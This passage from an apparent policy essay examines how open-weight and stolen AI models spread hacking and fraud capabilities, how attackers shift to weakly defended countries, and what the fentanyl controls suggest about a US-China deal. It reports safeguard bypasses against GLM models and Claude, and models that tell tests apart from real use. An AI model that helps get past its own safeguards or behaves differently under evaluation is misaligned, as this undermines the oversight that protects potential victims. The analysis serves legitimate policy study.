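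A newcomer may not need to build a frontier model from scratch, either. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that both use the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the further training a model gets after the first and usually largest stage. Another team could in principle do the same to a model it had downloaded, though a small group might achieve much less than an experienced laboratory like Z.ai. The example mainly weakens the assumption that whoever controls the largest supercomputers also controls new hacking abilities.

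For some crimes, attackers need very little computing power. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) used scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. It also estimated the computing power AI would need to reproduce the text, image and audio work in past disinformation, fraud and extortion campaigns. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Common business and scientific uses of AI needed more, so a limit on computing power strict enough to stop the criminals would also stop many legitimate users.

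Puri's study measures the computing power needed to produce the material but does not show that the material would deceive anyone. Puri concedes that models this small may not yet be good enough for every campaign, and that high benchmark scores can exaggerate a model's usefulness. However, the small models available to attackers are improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 analysis which found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

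Finally, someone can copy or steal a closed model. Copying usually means distillation, or training a new model on large numbers of the original's answers. The copy can acquire much of the original's skill without its safeguards. Theft of the weights is worse, because the thief gets the whole model and can run it without the company's monitoring. The two governments could help by agreeing to investigate thefts from each other's companies, and each has a commercial reason to do so. But the thief may be a criminal group or another state, and once the weights are online, the model is effectively open.

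### Whether the available models are dangerous enough

Models outside a deal matter little unless they can do serious harm. Whether they can depends on the type of attack, and the evidence is much better for hacking than for biology.

Ordinary fraud does not need a frontier model, and a deal about frontier models would come too late to affect it. Hacking has changed more recently. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It succeeded against six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

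GLM-5.3's safeguards would not have been much of an obstacle. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers published this work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution. CAISI found a related weakness in the earlier GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack.

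These tests measure what the model can do when researchers run it, not how much it helps attackers, which is known as uplift. Measuring uplift would require comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not. A skilled attacker might have managed without GLM-5.3, and a beginner might not know what to ask it. The open models also remained well short of the best closed ones. On CAISI's test of attack-building, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

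*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a controlled trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

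The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit). So few people finished the whole sequence of tasks that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completing it.

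The trial's result is reassuring about novices using models from mid-2025, but less so about current open-weight models, because CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025. The trial also did not cover trained biologists, who might use a model very differently. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though it did not check whether the answers were correct. Bengio and colleagues also report that testing has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability.

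The available models are therefore capable enough to matter for fraud and much hacking. Nobody has shown that they are capable enough to matter for biological weapons, and the newest open models are too strong for the older trial to settle the question.

### The attacker's cheapest option

Safeguards make misuse slower and more expensive, but rarely impossible. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers measure safeguards by paying testers to get past them, recording how long the testers need, and comparing this with the time that would-be attackers are willing to spend.

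Their method concerns one company's model. An attacker who can choose among several will compare them, so the barrier for a given task *t* is

**B(t) = the lowest value of s(m) among all models m that can do t**

where s(m) is the cost of getting past the safeguards of model m, counting time, money and the risk of being caught. This is safety arbitrage in a single line. Models that cannot do the task drop out of the comparison, however weak their safeguards are.

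In a hypothetical case, only two models can do a certain task, one American and one Chinese, and both are closed. Getting past the safeguards takes 100 arbitrary units of effort for the American model and 40 for the Chinese one.

| Situation | First closed model | Second closed model | Open-weight model | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 100 | 40 | Not yet capable | 40 |
| After the deal | 100 | 100 | Not yet capable | 100 |
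| A capable open-weight model appears | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Both companies tighten their safeguards further | 500 | 500 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose 100 people want to carry out the attack, of whom 10 would accept a cost of 100, 30 a cost of 40, and 90 a cost of 5. The deal cuts the number who get help from 30 to 10. When the open-weight model arrives, the number rises to 90 with or without the deal.

So the deal delays attackers by the full lag only if it applies from the day the closed models acquire the ability. If the lag is five months and a rule takes three months to negotiate and apply, the rule gives only two months of protection. Washington and Beijing needed four months just to arrange a first conversation in 2026, so they could not sensibly negotiate a new rule for each danger. They would need a standing rule that companies apply before release. Such a rule would have some lasting value,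 because it would delay attackers' access to each new dangerous ability by a few months, though they could still get the older ones.

The figure of 5 is a simplification. Some people would find an account on a website much easier to use than running a large model themselves, so a deal would still have part of its effect on them. But they can also pay a hosting company to run an open model for them, and the price would not deter them. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved reliably, a closed model cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A deal that also required hosting companies to watch for misuse would make it harder for less skilled people to misuse open models, at least through hosts in the two countries.

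### What the bought time is worth

Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears at the frontier and when it spreads to many other models. On this view, the delay is valuable if governments and companies use it to prepare. AISI makes the same point about hacking, calling the delay "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed systems.

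Even a temporary deal can be useful, because software companies can repair flaws in a few months. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws, according to Fasano and colleagues. Common safeguards on closed models would make the existing lag safer by denying attackers the use of the same models while defenders work, but they would not lengthen it.

Whether five months is enough depends on what needs fixing. A large software company can write a fix in days, but users may take much longer to install it, and the Firefox result shows that publishing the fix can help an attacker. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a steep rise in reported flaws during October that will take a long time to level off. Passing laws on screening orders for genetic material, or setting up a new laboratory inspectorate, would take years, so a five-month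 buffer helps there only if the work has begun well before the dangerous ability appears.

The buffer also helps some institutions more than others. A bank in New York may have early access to the best defensive model and staff to act on its findings, while a public hospital in a poorer country may have neither. The United Nations panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. These countries may do nothing to prepare in the five months before they face the same open-weight model as everyone else.

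### Bringing open-weight models into the deal

The obvious remedy is to make the deal cover open-weight releases, which the two countries can influence because their companies make the best open-weight models. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. If only Chinese companies stopped publishing new weights, the wait for an open equivalent of a frontier model might grow from about three months to about six. It would grow further if American companies stopped too. This is the strongest form of the case for a two-country deal, and it holds for the most dangerous abilities despite leaks through small models and fraud.

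Restricting open-weight models would have drawbacks. Hospitals and banks can run these models on their own machines without sending data abroad, and researchers can study them in ways they cannot study closed ones. Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The criticism is persuasive for hospitals, but less so for software companies, which can use the same model to find and repair their own flaws.

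It would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a ban. Özcan and colleagues propose a more flexible, tiered system in which developers open a model only as far as tests show they can do so safely. The two governments could apply this to a short list of abilities and leave most models unrestricted. They could also require a company whose model is strong at hacking to wait, say, six months before publishing its weights. Added to a natural lag of five months, this delay would give defenders eleven months.

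They would have eleven months only if nobody else published first. If a developer in a third country could reach the same ability in eight months, they would have only eight, and a longer delay in China and the United States would just lose business for those countries' companies. None of the measurements above isolates the lag of the best developer outside the two countries, so the limit is unknown. No delay would affect GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people have already downloaded. The two governments could start such a scheme by themselves, but they would soon need France, and any other country with a capable open-weight developer, to adopt it too.

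## Where attacks land, and when one country's weakness endangers others

Open-weight models give attackers frontier capabilities after a delay of a few months, whatever Washington and Beijing agree. The damage therefore also depends on whom attackers target and how well those targets can defend themselves. Several of the best-documented attacks of 2025 and 2026 hit countries that neither build frontier models nor take part in the talks about them.

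### Four cases

Early in 2026, an attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls across over 55 countries in less than six weeks. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, attributes the intrusions to a Russian-speaking individual or small group who wanted money and had no known state backing. The attacker had modest skills and used at least two commercial AI services throughout the operation. The compromised devices clustered in South Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, West Africa, Northern Europe and Southeast Asia.

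In several organisations the attacker then copied complete databases of login details and targeted the backup systems. Criminals often do this before using ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Amazon reports no ransom demands, so the financial damage is unknown. Its investigators could study the operation closely because the attacker had left plans and stolen data on a publicly accessible server. They sent technical warnings to partners but mention no arrests.

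The second case is a theft of personal data from Mexican public bodies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The Israeli company Gambit Security discovered the theft. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit at first described a single hacker who took 150 gigabytes in about a month with help from Anthropic's Claude. By April, Gambit was describing a small group that had spent two and a half months inside nine agencies, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026). The data included tax records for 195 million identities and 15.5 million vehicle registrations. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the tax records presumably include companies, duplicates or people who have died.

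Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, and Gambit does not believe they worked for a foreign government. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the accounts involved. Gambit says ChatGPT gave the attackers useful advice, but OpenAI says its tools refused the requests that broke its rules. Claims Journal reports that Mexico's electoral institute had found no breach and that the state of Jalisco denied having one. Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic. But the misuse itself is not in doubt, because Anthropic accepted that someone had got past Claude's safeguards.

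Organised fraud causes much larger losses. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that scammers took between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 from people in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand (McPherson, 2026, for Reuters). Syndicates of mostly Chinese origin run many of these frauds from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. At least 300,000 people work in the industry, and traffickers brought many of them there from dozens of other countries, according to Lucente (2026) in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, published by the UN's crime research institute.

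Scammers use AI to write messages, clone voices and create false identities, but nobody knows how much of the money lost to fraud is due to AI. In March, the international police organisation INTERPOL (2026) said that AI-enhanced fraud was 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud. Part of that gap could exist because the gangs that already made the most money were the first to adopt AI. Lucente finds no systematic evidence on how widely criminals use these tools or how much the tools help them.

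In the fourth case, from Uganda, a deepfake video (an AI-made imitation of a real person) showed a prominent public figure promoting a false investment scheme. Victims lost more than $2 million before the authorities stepped in, according to INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026*, which draws on a survey of 36 African countries. The report does not identify the fraudsters or the AI model used to make the video.

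The report says that reported cybercrime losses across Africa rose from $192 million to $484 million between 2024 and 2025, while the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. The average loss per victim stayed at about $5,500, so nearly all the increase came from the number of victims. This pattern would be expected if AI mainly let criminals approach more people, but better reporting would also produce it.

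INTERPOL (2026) announced in August that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa. The figure seems to come from adding the 47% of survey respondents who saw AI in cases "occasionally" to the 8% who saw it "frequently". If so, it measures how many respondents had seen AI in cases, and the share of crimes involving AI could be far lower.

| Case | Attacker | AI used | Where the victims were | Response |
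|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall intrusions, 2026 | Russian-speaking person or small group | At least two commercial services | More than 55 countries | Amazon warned partners |
| Mexican data theft, 2025–26 | Unknown, probably a small group | Claude and OpenAI models | Mexico | Gambit found it and the AI companies closed accounts |
| Scam centres, 2025 | Syndicates of mostly Chinese origin | Various | Worldwide | Police raids in several regions |
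| Ugandan deepfake, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Uganda | Ugandan authorities |

The Mexican case gives some support to a deal between the countries that supply the models. Both AI companies were American, and they could cut the attackers off when the Mexican government could not. But they did so too late to save the data, and Mexico had to rebuild the agencies' systems.

### The lowest wall, the total and the best shot

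Whether a weakness in Mexico or Uganda endangers other countries depends on how countries' protections combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three possibilities in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). In a "weakest-link" case, everyone's safety depends on the least protected member. If each landowner on a low-lying island builds a section of the sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest section. In the ordinary case, safety depends on the sum of efforts, as when every factory on a river cuts its pollution. In a "best-shot" case, only the best single effort counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

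If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of the members, the protection everyone gets is

- **min(x₁, …, xₙ)** in a weakest-link problem,
- **x₁ + … + xₙ** when efforts add up,
- **max(x₁, …, xₙ)** in a best-shot case.

Suppose two powers each have a protection score of 9, and three other countries have scores of 6, 4 and 2. The powers can either add one point each to their own scores or add two points to the weakest country's.

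| | Weakest link | Sum | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (9, 9, 6, 4, 2) | 2 | 30 | 9 |
| The two powers each add a point (10, 10, 6, 4, 2) | 2 | 32 | 10 |
| The weakest country gains two points (9, 9, 6, 4, 4) | 4 | 32 | 9 |

A two-country effort achieves nothing in the weakest-link column, where everyone's security depends on the least protected country. It is the better choice in the best-shot column, where security depends on the strongest single effort. When security depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, bilateral cooperation and international capacity-building are equally good for the world as a whole.

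Hirshleifer also found that voluntary protection falls short by less in weakest-link cases than in best-shot cases. A landowner who neglects the wall floods their own land too, while in best-shot cases everyone can wait for somebody else to act. The weakest-link result assumes that the members have similar means and similar things to lose. A poor country may sensibly choose a low wall if its people face more urgent dangers. Its richer neighbours would then gain more from raising that wall than from adding to their own.

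### Which threats fit which case

Few threats fit one case at every stage, so it helps to separate preventing an attack from limiting its effects.

| Threat | What protection mostly depends on | Important exception |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered contagious pathogen | The least protected place an attacker can use | One good vaccine can serve everyone |
| Attack on shared software | The best effort to find and repair the flaw | Every user still has to install the repair |
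| Fraud | The sum of work by police, banks and phone companies | Stolen money can leave through the laxest country |
| Local attack | The target's own defences | One intelligence service's warning can prevent it |

A contagious pathogen comes closest to the sea wall, where the lowest section determines everyone's protection. An attacker who cannot buy genetic material in a country with strict screening can try a country without it. Poor disease surveillance then adds to the damage by delaying detection. The West African Ebola epidemic, a natural outbreak, began in Guinea in December 2013, but laboratories did not identify the virus until March 2014. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker has to reach the weak country, find a place to work there and avoid notice as a stranger. Economists call this a "weaker-link" case, in which the least protected member still matters most but improvements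 elsewhere also help.

Finding flaws in shared software is a best-shot case, because once one company repairs a widely used program, its users in every country can install the repair. The United States and China are well suited to this work because their AI models are strong. Installing the repair is slower and depends on each user. If malicious software spreads by itself, a hospital that has not installed the repair also exposes the networks connected to it. In 2017 an attack called NotPetya entered through a Ukrainian accounting program and soon disrupted ports run by the Danish shipping company Maersk. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but a criminal group's program could spread in the same way.

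Each bank that stops a false payment and each phone company that blocks a stolen number reduces fraud a little. Money laundering is the exception, because a gang needs only one country where it can launder the proceeds. Careful banks elsewhere may make little difference once the money has left. Lucente reports that some countries have become laundering and service centres for the scam economy without hosting scam compounds themselves.

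An attack on one city's power supply or on a single crowd does most of its damage locally. Each country's defenses protect only that country against such attacks. Other countries' reasons to help are therefore mostly moral or diplomatic, unless their efforts to protect themselves have made the attack more likely.

### When protection moves the attacker

That can happen through displacement, the move of attackers to other places, suppliers or methods when one is closed to them. In a simple model, an attacker compares possible targets and chooses the one with the highest value of

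**chance of success × damage**

In a hypothetical case, an attack on either of two well-protected powers has a 0.2 chance of success and would do 10 units of damage. An attack on a weaker state has a 0.5 chance of success but would do only 3 units of damage, because there is less to destroy. The two powers then cooperate and halve the chance of a successful attack on themselves. The table compares this kind of attack with the release of a pathogen that does 10 units of damage wherever it starts.

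| | Protected power | Weaker state | Attacker chooses | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local damage, before | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | The power | 2 |
| Local damage, after | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | The weaker state | 1.5 |
| Pathogen, before | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | The weaker state | 5 |
| Pathogen, after | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | The weaker state | 5 |

For local damage, the world's expected harm falls from 2 to 1.5, but all the remaining harm now falls on a country that had no part in the arrangement. Officials in the two powers would see their own harm fall from 2 to zero and might call the policy a complete success, although three quarters of that harm had only moved abroad. For the pathogen, the two powers' efforts change nothing, because the attacker already preferred the weaker state.

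The attacker's next-best target limits how much the powers can achieve by protecting themselves. Once the chance of success against the power drops below 0.15, the attacker switches to the weaker state. Further protection at home then benefits no one, because expected harm stays at 1.5 until somebody strengthens the weaker state.

In the model, whether the powers have a selfish reason to help depends on the type of attack. Suppose they help the weaker state cut the attacker's chance of success there from 0.5 to 0.3. If the attack does only local damage, the weaker state is now worth 0.9 to the attacker, less than the 1 available from attacking a power, so the attacker goes back to targeting a power. World harm falls from 1.5 to 1, but the powers' own harm rises from 0 to 1. If the attack uses the pathogen, the same help cuts expected harm from 5 to 3 and the attacker still targets the weaker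 state, so every country the disease would have reached is safer, including the powers. The powers therefore have a much more reliable selfish reason to pay for biological security abroad than for the protection of foreign banks.

AI could shift targets even if nobody improved their defences. In the firewall case, AWS found that the attacker failed repeatedly against well-maintained systems and succeeded against those with basic security gaps. If AI helps most against weak targets, it might raise the chance of success in the weaker state from 0.5 to 0.7 and leave the power's at 0.2. The weaker state would then be worth 2.1 to the attacker and the power 2, so the attacker would choose the weaker state. One case is slim evidence that AI helps most against weak targets, and stronger models might later help more against good defences.

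For simplicity, the example holds the number of attempts constant. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) instead includes attempts as a factor, treating expected harm from terrorism as attempt rate × success rate × severity. An attacker discouraged by better defences may give up, which reduces the attempt rate everywhere.

In the example, the attacker also values exactly the damage that victims suffer. Under that assumption, displacement can shrink the benefit of protection but never make the world worse off. Displacement can do net harm if the attacker instead cares about something else, such as a ransom, because a small hospital with no backup systems may pay little while its patients suffer a great deal. If the attack worth 3 to the attacker does 6 units of harm, moving it to the weaker state raises expected harm from 2 to 3.

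### Evidence that attackers move

Research on terrorism gives the best evidence of displacement, although it predates modern AI. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to study the effects of particular defences. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on embassies fell, but assassinations of officials outside them increased. Terrorists had changed their methods, but this does not show that they would also change countries.

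Enders and Sandler expected tighter security in rich countries after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to push terrorism towards poor ones. In *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism among Countries by Income Class and Geography after 9/11* (2006), which used data up to 2003, they found this shift only in attacks that caused American casualties. They also found a shift towards the Middle East and Asia, where attackers could sometimes reach American people and property.

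This result suggests a more specific kind of displacement than the one in the worked example. When American airports become safer, a group with a grievance against the United States looks for Americans in less protected places rather than turning against a country such as Uganda. Harm that moves abroad may therefore still fall on the powers' own citizens, embassies and companies, which gives Washington and Beijing a stronger interest in other countries' security than in the example.

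Criminals who want money are less particular about whom they attack, so displacement should be easier to find among them. INTERPOL describes a possible case. Nigeria reduced fraud in 2024 by linking phone registrations to its national identity database, and in 2025 the hotspots shifted to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania, where identity checks had gaps. The timing is consistent with displacement, but fraud could have grown in those countries anyway as more people used mobile money. In the same report, INTERPOL says that mobile fraud attempts in Tanzania fell by 19% after stricter phone registration. That seems to conflict with listing Tanzania as a new hotspot, though the two findings may cover different kinds of fraud.

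Scam centres have also moved. McPherson reports UNODC's finding that gangs under pressure in Myanmar and Laos have relocated to East Timor, Pacific island states and parts of Africa. UNODC calls their search for weak regulation "jurisdiction shopping". Moving a gang's base does not necessarily change its victims. A gang can move its staff from Laos to East Timor and keep defrauding the same people in Australia.

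Police pressure may also explain less of the spread than it seems to. Fortune quotes Benedikt Hofmann of UNODC as calling the industry's arrival in new regions partly "a natural expansion" and partly a hedge against future disruption. Some scam centres might therefore have opened abroad even without the raids. To measure displacement, researchers would need to compare the growth of centres abroad with what would have happened without the raids, and nobody has reliable figures for that.

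### Attackers who stay where they are

Many attackers have a particular enemy and would not switch to another if that enemy became harder to attack. The Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara, accounted for more than half of the world's deaths from terrorism in 2025, according to Lucente. The armed groups there tax gold mines and compete for territory. Stronger defenses in New York and Shanghai did not drive them to the Sahel, and a deal that protected those cities would not make them leave. The people most exposed to terrorism already live in weak states, whether or not protecting other countries diverts more attacks to them.

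The example can be extended to partial displacement. Suppose 100 attackers initially target the power, with an expected harm of 2 each, or 200 in total. After the power improves its defences, 40 keep targeting it because their grievance is with that country, and 60 move to the weaker state. The expected harm is now 1 for each attacker who stays and 1.5 for each who moves, so the total falls to 130. It would have been 150 if all of them had moved and 100 if none had. Two-country protection therefore reduces total harm more when some attackers don't move, although the powers still suffer some of the attacks.

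Mass attackers may not choose between countries at all. The person behind the firewall intrusions searched automatically for exposed devices, and AWS judges that this hit victims regardless of sector. When an attacker can hit every weak target at once, protecting one does not divert the attacker to the others, because they were already being attacked. In the example, better defences would cut the harm such an attacker does to the two powers from 2 units to 1, while the weaker state would still suffer 1.5. Total harm would fall from 3.5 units to 2.5, so the powers' whole improvement would be a gain for the world.

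Displacement therefore depends on attackers having limited time. AI saves them time on tasks it can automate, such as sorting through stolen files. The attacker in the firewall case still had to decide which networks to pursue once inside, and chose the softer ones. One cluster of these was in Northern Europe, so weak targets are not confined to poor countries. They are often badly run offices in countries with excellent national institutions.

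Rich countries remain attractive targets because they have more to steal. If a successful attack on the power in the example were worth 20 instead of 10, halving the chance of success would still leave each attempt worth 2 on average, more than the 1.5 on offer elsewhere, so the attacker would stay. Fraudsters seem to reason this way. McPherson reports that scam operators have advertised for staff who speak German, Dutch, French and Norwegian, which suggests they are not turning away from Europe. INTERPOL describes South African groups that mainly target companies in the United States by impersonating their executives in emails.

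The same pattern appears within Africa. South Africa has some of the continent's most developed cyber rules and its best internet connections, and it accounted for 92% of the ransomware that the security company TrendAI detected there in 2025. But a security company detects attacks where it has customers, and INTERPOL suspects that low counts in Central Africa reflect poor reporting more than safety. The data therefore show that good connections attract criminals, but not how many attacks go unnoticed in countries where nobody counts them.

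Even a contagious disease can do most of its damage close to where it begins. The Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, and all but about 15 of them died in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ebola spreads through close contact, and patients are usually visibly ill when infectious, so countries with good hospitals could contain the few cases that arrived. The pathogen in the example does equal damage wherever it starts, so it would have to spread far more easily, as the virus that causes COVID-19 did. The weakest-link argument is strongest for the few pathogens that spread this easily, and weaker for poisons and for diseases that doctors can readily contain.

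### When a neighbour's weakness gets in

Displacement means that one country's protection can harm others, but when danger travels between countries, protection in one place helps everyone connected to it. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal modelled this in *Interdependent Security* (2003), with airline baggage as their main example. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. A Scottish court later found that the suitcase containing the bomb had travelled from Malta through Frankfurt before being loaded at Heathrow, so better screening of the passengers who boarded in London would not have stopped it.

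Suppose an airline can pay a cost c to screen its own bags. Without screening, the chance that one of those bags carries a bomb is p. If a partner airline does not screen, the chance that a bomb arrives on a transferred bag is q. The loss of the aircraft is L. If the partner screens, the first airline gains from screening whenever c is less than pL. If the partner does not, the condition becomes

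**c < p(1 − q)L**

The extra term appears because an airline can lose an aircraft only once. With probability q, the partner's bag destroys it anyway, so the money spent on screening is wasted.

Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is 100, screening costs 8, p = 0.1 and q = 0.3. Screening saves an airline 10 if its partner also screens, but only 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 = 7 if its partner doesn't. That is less than screening costs, so the airline won't screen either. Both may end up without screening even though both would be better off if they screened. But if one starts, the other has a reason to follow. Heal and Kunreuther showed that in a larger group a few members can sometimes "tip" all the rest in this way.

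This offers some hope for a two-country deal. If China and the United States were the main sources of a danger, their safeguards would give other countries more reason to invest in their own. Hospitals and banks everywhere would benefit more from good defences if fewer attacks arrived through trusted American or Chinese software. But in the model, a member joins only if protection costs less than it saves. A health ministry that cannot afford a laboratory inspectorate will not create one even if China and the United States adopt safeguards.

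The model concerns whether a member wants to protect itself, but much of the danger from weak states arises when attackers use them as bases. A country may suffer little from fraud or terrorism organised on its territory and so have little reason to spend money on stopping it. INTERPOL reports that terrorist groups in parts of Africa have raised money through fraud, especially with cryptocurrency, so victims of online scams in a rich country may be paying for attacks in a poor one.

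Skills, like money, can cross borders. Kempkey and colleagues argue that conflict zones teach what AI models mostly cannot, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions and avoid countermeasures. They point to drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and reached 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. People linked to cartels have reportedly joined foreign volunteers in Ukraine to get drone training, though the rise in attacks came before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues add that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread so far, though AI methods could spread by the same route.

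The powers depend most directly on foreign police, as in the hypothetical Texas power cut. In 2025, for instance, Ivorian authorities arrested four suspects over the sexual blackmail of an American teenager three years earlier. It was one of the first cross-border cases of its kind in Africa. But in INTERPOL's survey, 94% of African police agencies said they lacked adequate tools to examine digital evidence, and many countries had fewer than ten cybercrime officers.

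## What earlier agreements against non-state threats achieved

Governments have tried several times to keep dangerous goods or money from criminals and terrorists who can move to wherever police and regulators are weakest. China's 2019 controls on fentanyl came out of talks with the United States, so they are the closest precedent for a US-China deal on AI. Three other efforts each began with a different group of states and used different means to bring in the rest.

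| Agreement | Members | Duties | Help to weaker states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl control, 2019 | China, after talks with the United States | China controls the drugs under its own law | None in the agreement |
| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, 2006 | About 90 states, led by the United States and Russia | Eight voluntary principles | Workshops and exercises |
| UN Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 | All UN members | Binding laws and controls on weapons and related materials | A committee passes requests to possible donors |
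| Financial Action Task Force, 1989 | About 40 members, though more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards | Laws, supervision of banks and regular reviews | Advice and training, mostly from other bodies |

### The fentanyl deal

Fentanyl is a synthetic painkiller about 50 times as strong as heroin. China was the source of 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from shipments in 2016 and 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Chinese law at the time controlled particular molecules, so a chemist could alter one slightly and sell the result legally.

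After Xi met Trump in Buenos Aires in December 2018, China announced that it would control all fentanyl-type drugs as a class. Beijing said it did so partly "to respond to the U.S. side's concern" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2021). The law took effect on May 1, 2019, only five months after the meeting. Only China took on a new duty, no foreign inspectors would check its enforcement, and the deal included no help for countries to which the trade might move.

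Direct shipments of fentanyl from China almost ended. US customs officers seized fentanyl from China 352 times in the fiscal year that ended in September 2018, but 10 times in the first ten months of fiscal 2020, according to *Synthetic Opioids*, a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669 over the same period.

The timing makes it hard to credit the law with most of the fall. Monthly seizures from China dropped from 76 in December 2017 to three in May 2018, a year before the law took effect and seven months before the presidents met. GAO suggests that traffickers may have anticipated the law, or may have reacted to American enforcement, including a similar ban in February 2018. It could not separate these causes. The law may still have kept shipments from rising again.

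Mexican fentanyl did not replace Chinese fentanyl pound for pound, either. *Illicit Fentanyl from China* (Greenwood and Fashola, 2021) reports that officers seized 278 pounds from China and 1,500 from Mexico in 2018. In 2019 they seized 2,660 pounds from Mexico, but under 12 from China in the first eight months. Fentanyl mailed from China was usually more than 90% pure, while Mexican fentanyl was less than 10% pure. If the purities were exactly 90% and 10%, the seizures contained about 400 pounds of pure fentanyl in 2018 and about 276 in 2019, a fall of almost a third even though the total weight rose by half. Seizures are an imperfect guide to the whole trade, though, because officers may find a large load in a truck more easily than a small parcel in the mail.

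Opioid overdose deaths in the United States kept rising after China's law, from 50,963 in 2019 to an estimated 69,710 in 2020, although the pandemic contributed to the increase. Deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 77,695 in the year to June 2023, four years after the law.

### Where the fentanyl trade went

Chinese suppliers had turned to precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl. China had controlled two important ones in 2018, so traffickers switched to a substitute called 4-AP. By 2021, researchers had found at least four more substitutes on sale. Criminal groups in Mexico bought the chemicals, made the fentanyl and took it across the border. Fentanyl was cheaper for them to make than heroin, and Mexican authorities were destroying their poppy fields, so some of the growth in Mexico's share would probably have happened without the Chinese law.

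India, which was not part of the 2018 deal, also became more important to the fentanyl trade. Wang and Lassi (2022), in *Combating illicit fentanyl*, argue that Chinese regulation was shifting illegal production to India, and that this risked leading more Indians to start using the drug. In March 2026, American intelligence agencies named China and India as the main sources of precursors.

Beijing could have closed the gap for 4-AP by controlling it too, but tensions with Washington delayed this. As of July 2022, China had still not reported controlling 4-AP and two related precursors (Congressional Research Service, 2022). By then Beijing was complaining that American actions had "greatly affected China's goodwill to help". The next month it suspended counternarcotics talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The two governments resumed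 the talks only after Xi met Biden near San Francisco in November 2023, as Liu (2026) recounts in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*. China began controlling 4-AP in September 2024, more than four years after American officials reported the switch to it.

Cooperation has since become more practical. In a 2024 case, American prosecutors indicted a chemical company in Hubei, while Chinese police arrested suspects and the authorities dissolved the firm. In November 2025, China restricted exports of 13 precursors to North America. The US State Department still called Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque" in 2025.

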